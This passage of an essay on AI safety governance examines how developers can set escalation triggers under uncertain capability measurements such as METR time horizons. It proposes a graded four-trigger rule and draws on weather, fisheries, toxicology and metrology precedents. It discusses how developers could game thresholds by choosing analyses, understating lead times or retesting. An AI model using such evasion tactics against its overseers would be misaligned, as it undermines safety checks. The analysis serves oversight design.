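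A board that hears only "2.5%" may react in the same way. The developer should also tell the board the level at which it had agreed to act and how fast the figure is rising. In the running example, the chance of a crossing within 12 months was about 0.15% four months before the first alarm, so it has risen roughly 16-fold. That comparison is useful only alongside the 2.5%, because "16 times as likely" on its own could be used to justify almost anything.

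Explaining the alarm afterwards is sensible, though the evidence for it is weaker. LeClerc cites research on driver warning systems in which people tolerated false alarms better if they could see what had caused them. But when Bolton and Katok explained in advance how they had worked out their recommendations, students did not follow the recommendations significantly more often, and the explanation reduced the effect of past errors only slightly. The National Weather Service has no procedure for telling the public that a tornado warning was false, or why.

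An AI developer can at least report something definite after a year. If progress has followed the central estimate, it could tell the board that the best model's horizon has grown from 2 hours to 16, that it now expects the crossing in about eight months, and that the safeguards are ready. If the horizon is still 3 hours, it should say that the projection was too high. Either report is more useful than dropping the alarm without explanation.

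The response should also be easy to carry out where possible. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, each ten-point rise in a county's false-alarm rate lowered the odds of taking shelter, as opposed to doing nothing, by about 39%, but lowered the odds of looking for more information or protecting property by only about 24%. Households with an emergency plan were also much more likely to act. This may be because careful people are more likely to make plans, but a board that has already agreed what each alarm requires has less to argue about when one comes.

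At the invented costs given earlier, 39 unnecessary rounds of tests and board reports at $0.5 million each would cost about $20 million, well below the $50 million assumed for one late round. Thirty-nine unnecessary three-month halts at $3 billion each would cost $117 billion, and few boards would still respond to the alarms by the third halt.

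## What if the band is too wide to guide a decision?

A board can tolerate alarms that usually come early if each one gives it information about the model. But when the uncertainty band is very wide, an alarm mostly reflects how poor the tests are. An upper-bound rule then requires escalation almost regardless of what the model can do, and staff learn to override it. A rule that requires proof before escalation has the opposite problem: it never leads to escalation, because the tests are too imprecise to provide proof. METR's recent measurements are noisy enough to cause both problems.

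### One set of measurements, two failures

The running example has a 64-hour threshold and a 12-month lead time. Horizons that double every four months grow eightfold in that time, so an upper-bound rule triggers escalation once the top of METR's interval for today's model reaches 8 hours, which projects to 64. Someone who wants proof would wait for the bottom of that interval to reach 64 hours. The table applies both tests to real models. It includes only measurement error, so a full projection would have an even wider band.

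| Model | Measured horizon | 95% interval | Top of the interval after 12 months' growth | Bottom of the interval today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025), first estimate | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 37 h | 1.1 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), first estimate | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 163 h | 1.8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5, revised tasks | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 97 h | 2.8 h |
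| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 528 h | 5.3 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | 440 h | 8.5 h |

The upper-bound rule first triggers escalation with Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025, and it does so for every later model in the table. The central estimate, also multiplied by eight, first passes 64 hours with Opus 4.6, so using the upper bound would have given about two months of extra warning.

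By February the alarm is much less informative. The upper bound is more than eight times the threshold, and with a band that wide, the alarm would have switched off only if METR had measured a horizon of under an hour and a half. Staff who know that no plausible test result could have switched it off have some reason to ignore it. Ignoring it here would be a serious mistake, though, because by then the central estimate also warrants escalation.

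If a committee overrides the rule because 528 hours seems absurd, but doesn't name the figure it would accept, the company is acting on an unwritten percentile rather than the central estimate, and that percentile can change from one meeting to the next.

Someone waiting for proof of a 64-hour horizon is still hardly any closer to having it. The bottom of the interval has risen to 8.5 hours, and METR's tests could not show a 64-hour horizon anyway, because none of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements in that range "unstable". METR thinks the tests could still distinguish a much more capable model from today's best, but could not measure the gap between them.

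Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put this problem into a formula. They treat the result of a set of tests as the highest level of danger that the tests manage to reveal, which makes it a lower bound on what the model can do. Let r be the sensitivity of the tests, meaning the rate at which they pick up a given level of danger. If r is constant, and the model's true ability is x beyond the threshold, then

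chance that the tests have revealed the crossing = 1 − e^(−r × x).

If x is measured in doublings and the sensitivity r is 0.5, the tests have a 39% chance of revealing the crossing when the model is one doubling past the threshold, and a 78% chance when it is three doublings past. With a sensitivity of 2, the chance is already 86% after one doubling. If there are no tests above the threshold, r and the chance of detection are both zero there, so no test would ever show that the model is dangerous, however capable it became.

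### When is it right to discount an upper bound?

METR published its first estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon in December 2025 and said it did not believe the top of the interval. It explained that it had too few long tasks to set a confident upper bound, and that it would be surprised if the true horizon were 20 hours or more.

A shortage of long tasks explains why the interval is so wide, but it isn't a reason to lower the upper bound, because it also means that the tests can't exclude 20 hours. The reason to lower the bound is that METR had other evidence that made 20 hours unlikely. It had used the model, tried it on tasks outside the set and looked at its scores on other benchmarks.

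A developer can combine such evidence with the measurement instead of discarding the top of the band. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the other evidence points to a horizon of about 4 hours, with a standard deviation of three-quarters of a doubling. The upper half of METR's interval implies a standard deviation of just over one doubling. Weighting each source by its precision gives a central estimate of about 4 hours 15 minutes and a 97.5th percentile of about 10 hours, half the figure METR published.

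METR's judgement held up fairly well. In January, using more long tasks, METR found that the top of the interval had fallen to about 12 hours, although the central estimate had risen. The stakes were also moderate, because at one doubling every four months, the difference between 20 hours and 12 amounts to three months of warning.

With the next model, Opus 4.6, ignoring the top of METR's interval would have been a mistake. The interval reached 66 hours. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally either, but this time the other evidence suggested a longer horizon. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. Cotra thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on work of that kind.

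Discounting the upper bound is sound if the evidence for doing so could also have raised the bound, and if the result is a new number that someone can check. It defeats the rule if the developer looks for reasons only after the bound has crossed the threshold. "The tests lack long tasks" is an especially dangerous reason to accept on its own, because it will be true of nearly every frontier model, and a company that accepts it once would have the same reason to discount the bound for the others.

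Some of the width may also be impossible to remove. Cotra wonders whether a time horizon starts to lose its meaning at several weeks of work, because people can split most projects of that length into smaller pieces. If so, a claim that a model has a 300-hour horizon might be neither right nor wrong, and more tests would not settle it. A developer whose threshold lies in that range would then need a different measure of danger.

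### Who gains from a wide band?

How much a developer gains from better tests depends on which rule it uses, as METR's January revision shows. The next table compares the first and revised estimates for Opus 4.5, again assuming four-month doublings.

| Rule acts on | Effect of the revised tasks on the date of escalation |
|---|---|
| Top of the interval | About 3 months later |
| Central estimate | Less than 3 weeks earlier |
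| Bottom of the interval | About 2.5 months earlier |

Under the upper-bound rule, the tests give a developer three more months before it has to pay for safeguards. At the invented figure used earlier for classifiers, $40 million for six months, the delay saves about $20 million. Under a rule that demands proof, the same tests would bring the alarm forward, so a developer that wanted to carry on would be better off without them. Under a central-estimate rule, the band's width has no effect, so the developer has little reason to care about it.

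This is an advantage of acting on the upper bound, but the rule also gives developers an incentive to make the band look narrower than it is. A developer can leave out a source of error or pick the analysis that gives the lowest figure. METR (2026) showed how much such choices can matter in a note on its modelling assumptions. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR excluded the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and to 5 hours 20 minutes when it also corrected for errors in the human times.

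Neither step is unreasonable. Most of the first drop came from a handful of machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspected that the drop mainly showed how much a few tasks can matter. But in the running example, the central projection is 96 hours with the first figure and 43 hours with the last, so a developer using the central rule could choose whether to escalate by choosing its analysis. A developer using the top of the published interval would find this harder, because METR found that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside that interval. It would have to recalculate the whole band, and an outside evaluator is more likely to notice that.

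However, outside evaluators depend on the companies they measure. AI companies give METR the access and computing tokens it uses for its evaluations. Measuring one model's time horizon takes about a thousand runs and at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't have the capacity to cover every release. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 were among the recent models without a time horizon. An unmeasured model has no band, and under a poorly written rule that might count as a reason not to escalate.

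Companies can also keep the public's band wide by withholding information. Anthropic's redactions in METR's October assessment are an example, although METR kept the right to reveal whether its findings depended on the missing material. Such redactions would protect a company from having to act if outsiders first had to prove danger, but would make it escalate sooner if it had to act on the outsiders' upper bound. The upper-bound rule might be unfair to a company with real trade secrets, and the sensible compromise is to use the band of an evaluator who has seen everything.

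A new long task helps every developer whose models METR tests, but each would prefer that a rival paid for it. Bova and colleagues identify competition between laboratories and uncertainty about how fast capabilities will grow as main reasons why testing falls behind. They recommend dividing the money between tests near the current frontier and tests for much more severe dangers, which limits how long a crossing can go unnoticed. Money won't guarantee that the tasks are hard enough, though. Cotra thought in March that METR's evaluators might struggle to make tasks that would last the year. Improving the statistics costs less than making new tasks. METR found that its model predicted unseen results best when it gave every AI system the same slope instead of estimating one for each. Nguyen and Fithian likewise got more accurate predictions from the existing 228 tasks by using a more flexible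 curve.

Some developers also have a reason to make their models look dangerous. Anthropic presented Mythos as too dangerous to release, which The Decoder describes as a PR tactic that OpenAI had already used with GPT-2. A frightening upper bound can be good advertising, but a company has less reason to publicize one if doing so obliges it to delay a product.

### Doubt as a tactic

Other industries have found it useful to demand proof. The best-known case is the tobacco industry, which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). In December 1953, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, the heads of the large US tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The companies then paid for research and publicised whatever was still unknown about smoking and disease. In 1969 an executive wrote of the strategy,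 "Doubt is our product". Oreskes and Conway also describe a small group of physicists, some with ties to that campaign, who later used similar arguments against action on acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change.

Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson (2008), in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*, explain why demanding certainty is such an effective way to delay regulation. Because most scientific findings are probabilistic, opponents who persuade a regulator to wait for unambiguous evidence can postpone most rules for years, often decades, without winning the scientific argument. The doubts they raise can be legitimate, since there were real open questions about how smoking caused cancer, just as there are about Opus 4.6's time horizon.

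Applying the tobacco story directly to AI would be unfair. The people who complain most about the noise in time horizons work at METR, which is trying to reduce it, and Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out a danger. There is no public evidence that an AI developer has paid to create doubt as the tobacco companies did. But a developer can benefit from the same delay without a campaign if its policy requires proof that its tests can't provide.

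It helps to ask anyone who says the evidence is too uncertain what result would be enough, and whether any existing test could produce it. With a threshold of 64 hours and a longest task of 30 hours, no existing test could. A sincere sceptic should then want either longer tasks or a rule that doesn't depend on them.

### Can uncertainty be a reason to act?

The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues showed in *Scientific Uncertainty and Climate Change* (2014) that if each degree of warming does more damage than the last, more uncertainty about the amount of warming means more expected damage, even if the best estimate stays the same.

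Suppose damage equals the square of the warming in degrees. Three degrees for certain does 9 units of damage. An even chance of two or four degrees does an average of (4 + 16) / 2 = 10 units, and an even chance of one or five does an average of 13. The average warming is three degrees in each case, but as the range widens, the bad outcomes get worse by more than the good ones improve. Greater uncertainty is therefore a reason for more concern, not less.

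The argument applies to AI if harm also accelerates as models go further past a threshold, which is plausible for self-improving AI but not obvious for every danger. If a pathogen does about the same harm however easily a model could have designed it, the extra spread above the threshold adds little to the expected harm.

It also assumes that the central estimate does not change. Many of the doubts about time horizons are reasons to change it, and most of the alternative analyses in METR's note lowered the estimates for recent models. A sceptic who argues for a different central estimate is making a different claim from "nobody knows" and deserves a different answer.

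Under a rule that depends on the probability of crossing, a wider band strengthens the case for acting only if the central projection is below the threshold, as it is in the running example. If the central projection were 128 hours, one doubling above the threshold, widening the standard deviation from one doubling to two would lower the chance of a crossing from 84% to 69%. A 69% chance still justifies acting at any cost ratio above about 0.45, so the wider band would rarely change the decision.

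More awkwardly, this reasoning lets a developer strengthen the case for escalation by measuring badly. A developer that threw away half its tests would have a wider band and so more reason to escalate, although the model would be no more dangerous. That seems odd as a description of the danger, but it makes sense as a rule for acting under uncertainty, and it gives the developer a reason to measure better. The reasoning fails for steps that are themselves harmful, such as a long pause, because uncertainty about their effects can also raise the expected harm of acting.

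### A limit that falls when the survey is poor

US law has applied this idea to whales, dolphins and seals since 1994. The Marine Mammal Protection Act requires the government to calculate, for each population, how many animals people can kill each year without depleting it. Most of these deaths are accidents in fishing gear. The limit is the product of a minimum estimate of the population's size, half its maximum growth rate, and a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1.

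The government takes the minimum estimate from the 20th percentile of the survey result. How far that lies below the central estimate depends on the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard error divided by the estimate. On the usual assumption that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale,

minimum estimate = central estimate / exp(0.842 × √ln(1 + CV²)).

For a central estimate of 1,000 animals, a good survey with a CV of 0.2 gives a minimum of about 846, and a poor one with a CV of 0.8 gives about 553. The default growth rate for whales and dolphins is 4% a year, and the usual recovery factor for a population of unknown status is 0.5. Multiplying the minimum by half the growth rate and by the recovery factor gives a limit of about 8.5 deaths a year with the good survey and 5.5 with the poor one. Setting a limit doesn't require proof that fishing is harming the animals,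 and people who want a higher limit have a reason to support better surveys.

The 20th percentile came from simulations by the biologist Paul Wade (1998), in *Calculating Limits to the Allowable Human-Caused Mortality of Cetaceans and Pinnipeds*. Wade started from two goals. A population at its most productive size should still be at or above that size after 20 years, and one that had fallen to 30% of what its habitat could support should recover to its most productive size within 100 years. He simulated many populations that lost exactly as many animals as the formula allowed, and looked for a percentile at which at least 95% of them met each goal. The 20th was about right for both whales and seals.

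Wade then repeated the exercise with plausible biases in the data, such as a survey method that consistently overcounts animals. The 20th percentile alone was no longer enough, but it met both goals when combined with a recovery factor of 0.5. Random error and bias therefore have separate margins, each with an explicit size.

For a capability projection, the counterpart of the 20th percentile is the 80th, which corresponds to a cost ratio of only 4 under the cost-loss rule. Wade could use such a mild percentile and still reach a 95% goal because the formula has other margins and the government recalculates the limit as new surveys come in. The milder percentile also makes very wide bands more manageable. The upper half of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a CV slightly above 1, which is noisier than the poor whale survey, but the 80th percentile is only about 25 hours, compared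 with 66 hours for the 97.5th.

The comparison with fisheries is imperfect. A poor survey reduces a fishery's allowance of 8.5 animals a year by three, but an escalation rule is either triggered or not, so a slightly wider band can suddenly require a developer to do much more. The government carries out most fishery surveys, so a fishing company can press for a better one but usually can't buy it. An AI developer has more control over how well others can measure its models, so the incentive to improve measurement should work better for AI.

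The marine rule has also had a gap that an AI rule should avoid. Under long-standing guidelines from the National Marine Fisheries Service, a population estimate more than eight years old was normally too unreliable to use, and the limit became "undetermined". So although the rule lowered the limit when information was poor, it could leave a population with no limit when information was missing. An upper-bound rule for AI would have the same gap if it didn't cover models whose time horizon nobody has measured.

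### Lower limits in toxicology

Toxicologists used to feed groups of animals different doses of a chemical and look for the highest dose at which they saw no statistically significant harm. Regulators divided that dose by a safety factor to set a limit for people. But small experiments often miss harm. If a dose injures 10% of animals, a group of 10 has a 35% chance of showing no injuries, compared with about 0.5% for a group of 50. A company that tested fewer animals could therefore expect a higher permitted dose.

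*A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes* (Crump, 1984) proposed an alternative. The toxicologist fits a curve to all the results and finds the benchmark dose, at which the risk of harm rises by a chosen amount, often 10 percentage points. The regulator then starts from the lower confidence limit of that dose. Suppose the central estimate is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The lower limit might be 8 in a large study and 3 in a small one, so the company that ran the small study would face a much stricter rule. This is the same change as requiring tests to rule out danger instead of accepting that no test has shown it.

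But the lower limit is only the first margin. Regulators usually divide it by 10 in case people are more sensitive than animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. They may apply further factors if the studies are short or incomplete. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) objected that a series of cautious assumptions produces a final figure far more cautious than any of them, and that decision-makers can't see by how much.

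If an analyst multiplies four independent, equally uncertain quantities and uses the 95th percentile of each, the product is at about the 99.95th percentile. A developer that acted on it would be treating a late alarm as 2,000 times as bad as a false one, when it probably meant 19 times.

The same thing can happen in a capability projection. Suppose today's horizon and its growth over the next year each have a standard deviation of one doubling. If a developer adds the 97.5th percentiles of both, its upper bound is 3.9 doublings above the central estimate. The 97.5th percentile of the total is only 2.8 doublings above it, because the two errors are unlikely to be that large at once. Adding the margins brings escalation forward by more than four and a half months without anyone having decided that it should. METR avoided this in its projection for OpenAI by sampling the starting point and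 the growth rate together, although it then added another margin when it rounded 13 hours up to 20.

Nichols and Zeckhauser also warned that this kind of caution directs attention to the wrong dangers, because the least understood ones get the most alarming figures. Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of crossing its cyberattack threshold within a year, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, and a 5% chance of crossing its biological threshold, with a standard deviation of three doublings. The 97.5th percentile is 1.6 times the threshold for cyberattacks and 1.9 times the threshold for biology. Ranking the dangers by upper bound would lead the developer to put its security staff on biology first, although that crossing is one-sixth as likely. If a biological attack would be much worse, that harm might justify putting biology first, but the width of the band would not.

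## What would a workable rule look like?

A developer can use different percentiles for different decisions. When the upper bound of a projection reaches a capability threshold, the developer can start reversible steps that take few resources. It can start more resource-intensive steps when a lower percentile reaches the threshold, and stop training when the central estimate does. Anthropic has raised the possibility of earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds of this kind for automated AI research, but its policy had none as of July 2026.

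No AI developer is known to have adopted a graded rule with stated percentiles, so the rule and numbers below are a proposal. Several parts of the rule are already standard practice outside AI, and AI companies use weaker versions of some of them.

### Four triggers

In the running example, safeguards take 12 months. Suppose the first four months go into design work, which is cheap and easy to cancel, and the other eight into building. The developer could then use four triggers.

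| Trigger | What the developer has to do | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The 97.5th percentile for 12 months ahead reaches the threshold | Repeat the tests, report to the board and start designing safeguards | 39 |
| The 80th percentile for 8 months ahead reaches the threshold | Build the safeguards and finish them | 4 |
| Evaluators can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that the best model has crossed | Release new models only to vetted customers until the safeguards work | 19 |
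| The central estimate for the best model, including any still in training, reaches the threshold | Stop training more capable models until the safeguards work | 1 |

The first two projections cover exactly the time the remaining work will take. The last two triggers concern models that already exist, because a company can restrict a release or stop a training run within days.

A developer can justify using a higher percentile for steps that would waste little in a false alarm. A limited release loses fairly little revenue because vetted customers still pay, so it can use a higher percentile than the building work. The right percentile for a halt is the least certain. With the invented costs used earlier, it ranged from the 33rd to the 86th depending on what competitors did, and the central estimate is a compromise within that range.

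A developer whose safeguards already work can ignore the last two triggers, which gives it a reason to finish early.

### The running example, month by month

Suppose that progress follows the central path and that the tests are as precise as METR's were for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Suppose also that uncertainty, measured in doublings, grows in proportion to the time ahead, so that the standard deviation is one doubling for a 12-month projection and two-thirds of a doubling for an 8-month one.

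Over eight months, the median projection is two doublings of the horizon, and the 80th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations, or 0.56 doublings, above that. The second trigger therefore fires when the best model's horizon reaches about 11 hours, which is 2.56 doublings short of 64 hours.

| Month (today is 0) | Best model's horizon | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2 hours | The 97.5th percentile for month 8 reaches 64 hours. The developer repeats its tests, tells the board and starts design work. |
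| 0 | 4 hours | The design is ready. The 80th percentile for month 8 is only 24 hours, so the developer waits. |
| 4 | 8 hours | The 80th percentile for month 12 is 47 hours. The developer still waits. |
| 6 | 11 hours | The 80th percentile for month 14 reaches 64 hours. Building starts. |
| 12 | 34 hours | Evaluators can no longer rule out a crossing. New models go only to vetted customers. |
| 14 | 43 hours | The safeguards work, and the limits on release end. |
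| 16 | 64 hours | A model crosses the threshold. Training continues, because the safeguards are in place. |

A developer that used only the central estimate would start designing in month 4, start building in month 8 and finish in month 16, with no time to spare. Under the graded rule, the design is ready long before month 8, so building starts and ends two months earlier. But the developer pays for design work early and limits its releases for about six weeks. It could avoid the limits by starting to build six weeks sooner.

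The difference is larger if progress speeds up. Suppose that horizons double every three months from today, but the developer keeps projecting from the old trend. A model crosses the threshold in month 12. Under the graded rule, the developer starts building safeguards soon after month 4 and finishes soon after month 12, so it has to stop training for about ten days. Under the central rule, the safeguards are ready in month 15, so the developer has to stop training for three months or continue without them.

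If most of a project's cost comes in the first few weeks, the developer should apply the 80th percentile to the whole 12 months. In the example, it would then have to commit the money in less than three weeks.

### What the triggers need around them

Triggers alone are easy to evade, so the rule needs six supporting parts. The last column of the table describes current practice among AI developers.

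| Supporting part | What it prevents | Do AI developers do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile and method fixed in advance | Choosing the number after seeing the result | Not known |
| Maximum band width | Using poor tests as an excuse, or escalating on noise | Not known |
| Deadline for better measurement | Testing for ever instead of deciding | Not known |
| Conditions for standing down | Alarms that switch on and off, or never end | Informally |
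| Written reasons for any override | Exceptions that nobody can check later | In part |
| Reviewer outside the team that builds the model | A team judging its own work | In some cases |

#### Watches and warnings

Weather forecasters have long used separate levels of alert. Under the National Weather Service's *WFO Winter Weather Products Specification* (2023), a US forecast office can issue an outlook when a dangerous winter storm may develop, for people who need a long time to prepare. It should issue a watch once it is at least 50% confident that the storm will meet the local criteria, and a warning at 80%.

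This is a precedent for the grades but not for the percentiles. A watch at 50% confidence amounts to acting on the central estimate, and a warning at 80% to acting on the 20th percentile. Under the cost-loss rule, the implied cost ratios are 1 and 0.25. They are probably this low partly because people can prepare for snow in hours. The specification also says that too many false alarms make watches less effective. But it encourages forecasters to consider alerts at lower probabilities when a storm would do unusual harm, and the same reasoning supports a high percentile for a dangerous AI capability.

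A watch also can't stay on indefinitely. Forecasters update it at least every 12 hours, and they should cancel it or replace it with a warning or a milder advisory no later than 12 hours before the storm is due. An AI developer could have a similar deadline. In the running example, building takes eight months and would have to start by month 8 to finish by the central crossing date. By then, the board should have ordered the building work or cancelled the project and explained why. Under the second trigger, the board would normally have to decide two months earlier, but the deadline would matter if people were still arguing about the projection.

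#### Guard bands

Engineers face a similar choice when they check whether a product meets its specification. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) also known as JCGM 106, describes their options. They can compare the measurement directly with the limit, but a product that measures almost exactly at the limit has up to a 50% chance of being on the wrong side. They can also move the cutoff for acceptance away from the limit, which makes one kind of error rarer but the other more common. The gap between the limit and the new cutoff is called a guard band.

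With guarded acceptance, inspectors pass a product only if it measures well inside the limit. A common margin is twice the standard uncertainty, which keeps the chance of passing a bad product at or below 2.3%. With guarded rejection, inspectors reject a product only if it measures well outside the limit. The guide's example is a police radar with a 2% standard uncertainty on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. An officer who wants to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should write a ticket only if the radar reads 107 km/h or more.

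The third trigger is a form of guarded acceptance, since it places the line at 34 hours for a 64-hour threshold. A developer that treated its model as the police treat a driver, and required 95% confidence that the model had crossed the threshold, would wait until it measured 122 hours. On the central path, that is almost four months after the crossing. The police margin makes sense because a ticket is a punishment, and a regulator might reasonably ask for proof too before fining a company for crossing a threshold without safeguards. That reason doesn't apply to starting safeguard work, because it isn't a punishment.

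#### A limit on width

Guard bands become very wide when measurements are poor. As a second protection against this, OIML says the two sides can agree on a maximum uncertainty in advance. In one example, inspectors accept a measuring instrument only if the uncertainty of their test is at most a third of the largest error allowed for the instrument.

A reasonable limit for time horizons might be that the top of the 95% interval is no more than three times the central estimate. If horizons double every four months, a factor of three equals a little over six months of progress. METR's measurement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pass, with a ratio of 2.2. METR's first measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 would fail at 4.2, but the revised one would pass at 2.3, so better tasks can bring an interval back within the limit. The measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 would fail at 5.5.

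Exceeding the limit should require the developer to measure better by a certain date, while every step already triggered stays in force. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time horizon evaluation, so four weeks would be enough to repeat one. If someone has to create new tasks, four months, or one doubling of the time horizon, might be a fair deadline. A developer that misses the deadline should have to take the next step in the graded rule.

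In the running example, the best model reaches 16 hours, the limit of METR's January 2026 tasks, in month 8. A developer without longer tasks would have until month 12 to find some. If it found none, it would have to limit its releases, even if nobody could say how capable the model was.

Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They found that progress depended on the kind of task. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A developer that could choose its measure after seeing the results could therefore report either rapid progress towards automated research or hardly any.

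#### Fixing the method first

To prevent this, the developer has to publish its measure, projection method, percentiles and lead time before it sees the results, just as US law fixes the 20th percentile in advance for marine mammals. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an example policy that companies can adapt, has a useful format. The developer publishes two test scores for each danger. The first is an early warning threshold, below which it is confident that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The second is its best estimate of how a model at the capability threshold would score. The first is in effect an upper-bound line, and the second is a central-estimate line.

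The template leaves the scores blank. METR wrote it for developers behind the frontier and warns that its measures may be inadequate for the most advanced developers, so it is weaker evidence than an adopted policy.

A fixed method must still allow corrections. METR's March 2026 correction, for example, would move a trigger by up to 1.3 months. The developer could publish results under both methods and use the new one only after an outside reviewer agrees that it fixes a real mistake. Under METR's template, a committee approves policy changes at least two weeks before they take effect, and the developer records them in a public changelog. Two weeks is too short if a result is already due, so changes should apply only from the next round of tests.

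#### An outside reviewer

The template's early warning protocol gives outsiders power over development and deployment. Before training its leading model further, the developer has to write a safety case, an argument from evidence that the next round of training won't cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. A third party has to approve the safety case. The developer repeats the full evaluation after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every six months. An internal committee and an outside organisation then decide which capabilities they can rule out. If they can't rule one out, the developer has to put the safeguards in place or halt development and deployment until it can. It also has to halt if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security is adequate.

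Anthropic's policy is in force but gives reviewers less power. They can publish criticism of a Risk Report but can't block a training run. Its rules on independence are fairly strict. A reviewer's income and reputation must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must approve the choice of reviewer.

Under the graded rule, the reviewer's most important job would be to calculate the uncertainty band from the raw results, because a reviewer who sees only the final number can't tell whether the developer left out a source of error.

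#### Overrides

A sensible rule would leave some room for discretion. Koessler and colleagues argue that, as long as risk estimates remain unreliable, risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not be the sole basis of a strict rule. Weather offices also treat their warning criteria as guidance. A forecaster can issue a warning for light snow if it will fall at rush hour, or use a milder message where people are used to heavy snow.

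But an AI company has more to gain from holding back than a weather office does. Any senior safety employee should therefore be able to start the light steps early, while holding off should require the board's approval and written reasons. Those reasons should include the estimate at which the board would have acted, so that it can't quietly raise the figure next time. That approval should also expire. In the running example, approval granted in month 6 should end by month 8, when there is no more time to wait even on the central path.

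At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally approve a Risk Report, but the board and the trust must already approve it too if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers would create anyway. Each report must also discuss whether certain earlier decisions to use new models inside the company still look reasonable. Developers could review overrides in the same way.

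#### Standing down

Because measurements are noisy, an alarm that ends as soon as the estimate falls below the threshold will keep switching on and off. The developer could instead end the alarm only after the relevant percentile has stayed at least half a doubling below the threshold (under about 45 hours in the example) in two successive rounds of tests.

Suppose that a year after the first alarm the best model has reached only 3 hours, and the trend now implies a doubling every eight months. If the standard deviation is still one doubling, the 97.5th percentile for the following year is about 33 hours. The developer can stand down if the next round gives a similar result. It keeps the finished design, so responding to a second alarm would take less work than responding to the first.

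Companies have been vaguer about this. Anthropic, for example, did not say what test result would let it remove the ASL-3 safeguards from Claude Opus 4.

### Is the rule too complicated?

Four triggers, three of them at different percentiles above the median, are a lot to explain to a board, so the developer can convert them into measured horizons in advance. In the example, the board then needs to know only that the four steps start at 2, 11, 34 and 64 hours. These figures depend on the growth rate and the width of the band, so the developer would recalculate them on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months.

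A developer that tracks cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated research needs a separate set of figures for each, and the first two may have no measure as convenient as the time horizon. The developer could start with the danger it can measure best.

### Can a developer game it?

Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Fixing the percentile removes the most obvious way to do this, but a developer can gain more by understating the lead time. In the example, lowering the first trigger from the 97.5th percentile to the 90th delays it by less than three months. Claiming that the safeguards take six months instead of 12 delays it by almost ten months. If the safeguards really take 12 months and the developer starts all the work at the delayed trigger, it finishes two months after the crossing.

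The best check on a claimed lead time is to compare it with how long earlier projects took. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and has committed to grading its progress openly, so outsiders could build up a record of how long its projects take. A developer with no record should use the longest lead time that its security staff consider plausible, because underestimating lead time, like underestimating capability, is worse than overestimating it.

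### Can a developer keep testing for ever?

A committee that dislikes an alarm can always ask for another round of tests, and each request may sound reasonable. The rule limits the harm by continuing the steps already triggered during the new tests and moving to the next step if a deadline is missed, so the developer no longer benefits from delay.

A developer could still delay escalation by repeating tests if it were free to pick the lowest result. If five tests had independent errors of the size assumed in the example, the lowest result would be about two-thirds of a doubling too low on average, which would delay a trigger by more than two and a half months. The developer should therefore combine all valid results.

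A deadline can't guarantee that anybody will invent a good enough test. If nobody does, the rule will restrict some harmless models. A developer can avoid the restriction by persuading the reviewer with other evidence, such as trials with real users or failures on simpler tasks that the dangerous capability would require. METR's template allows this kind of argument, but the developer has to show that the model still fails after a serious effort to make it succeed.
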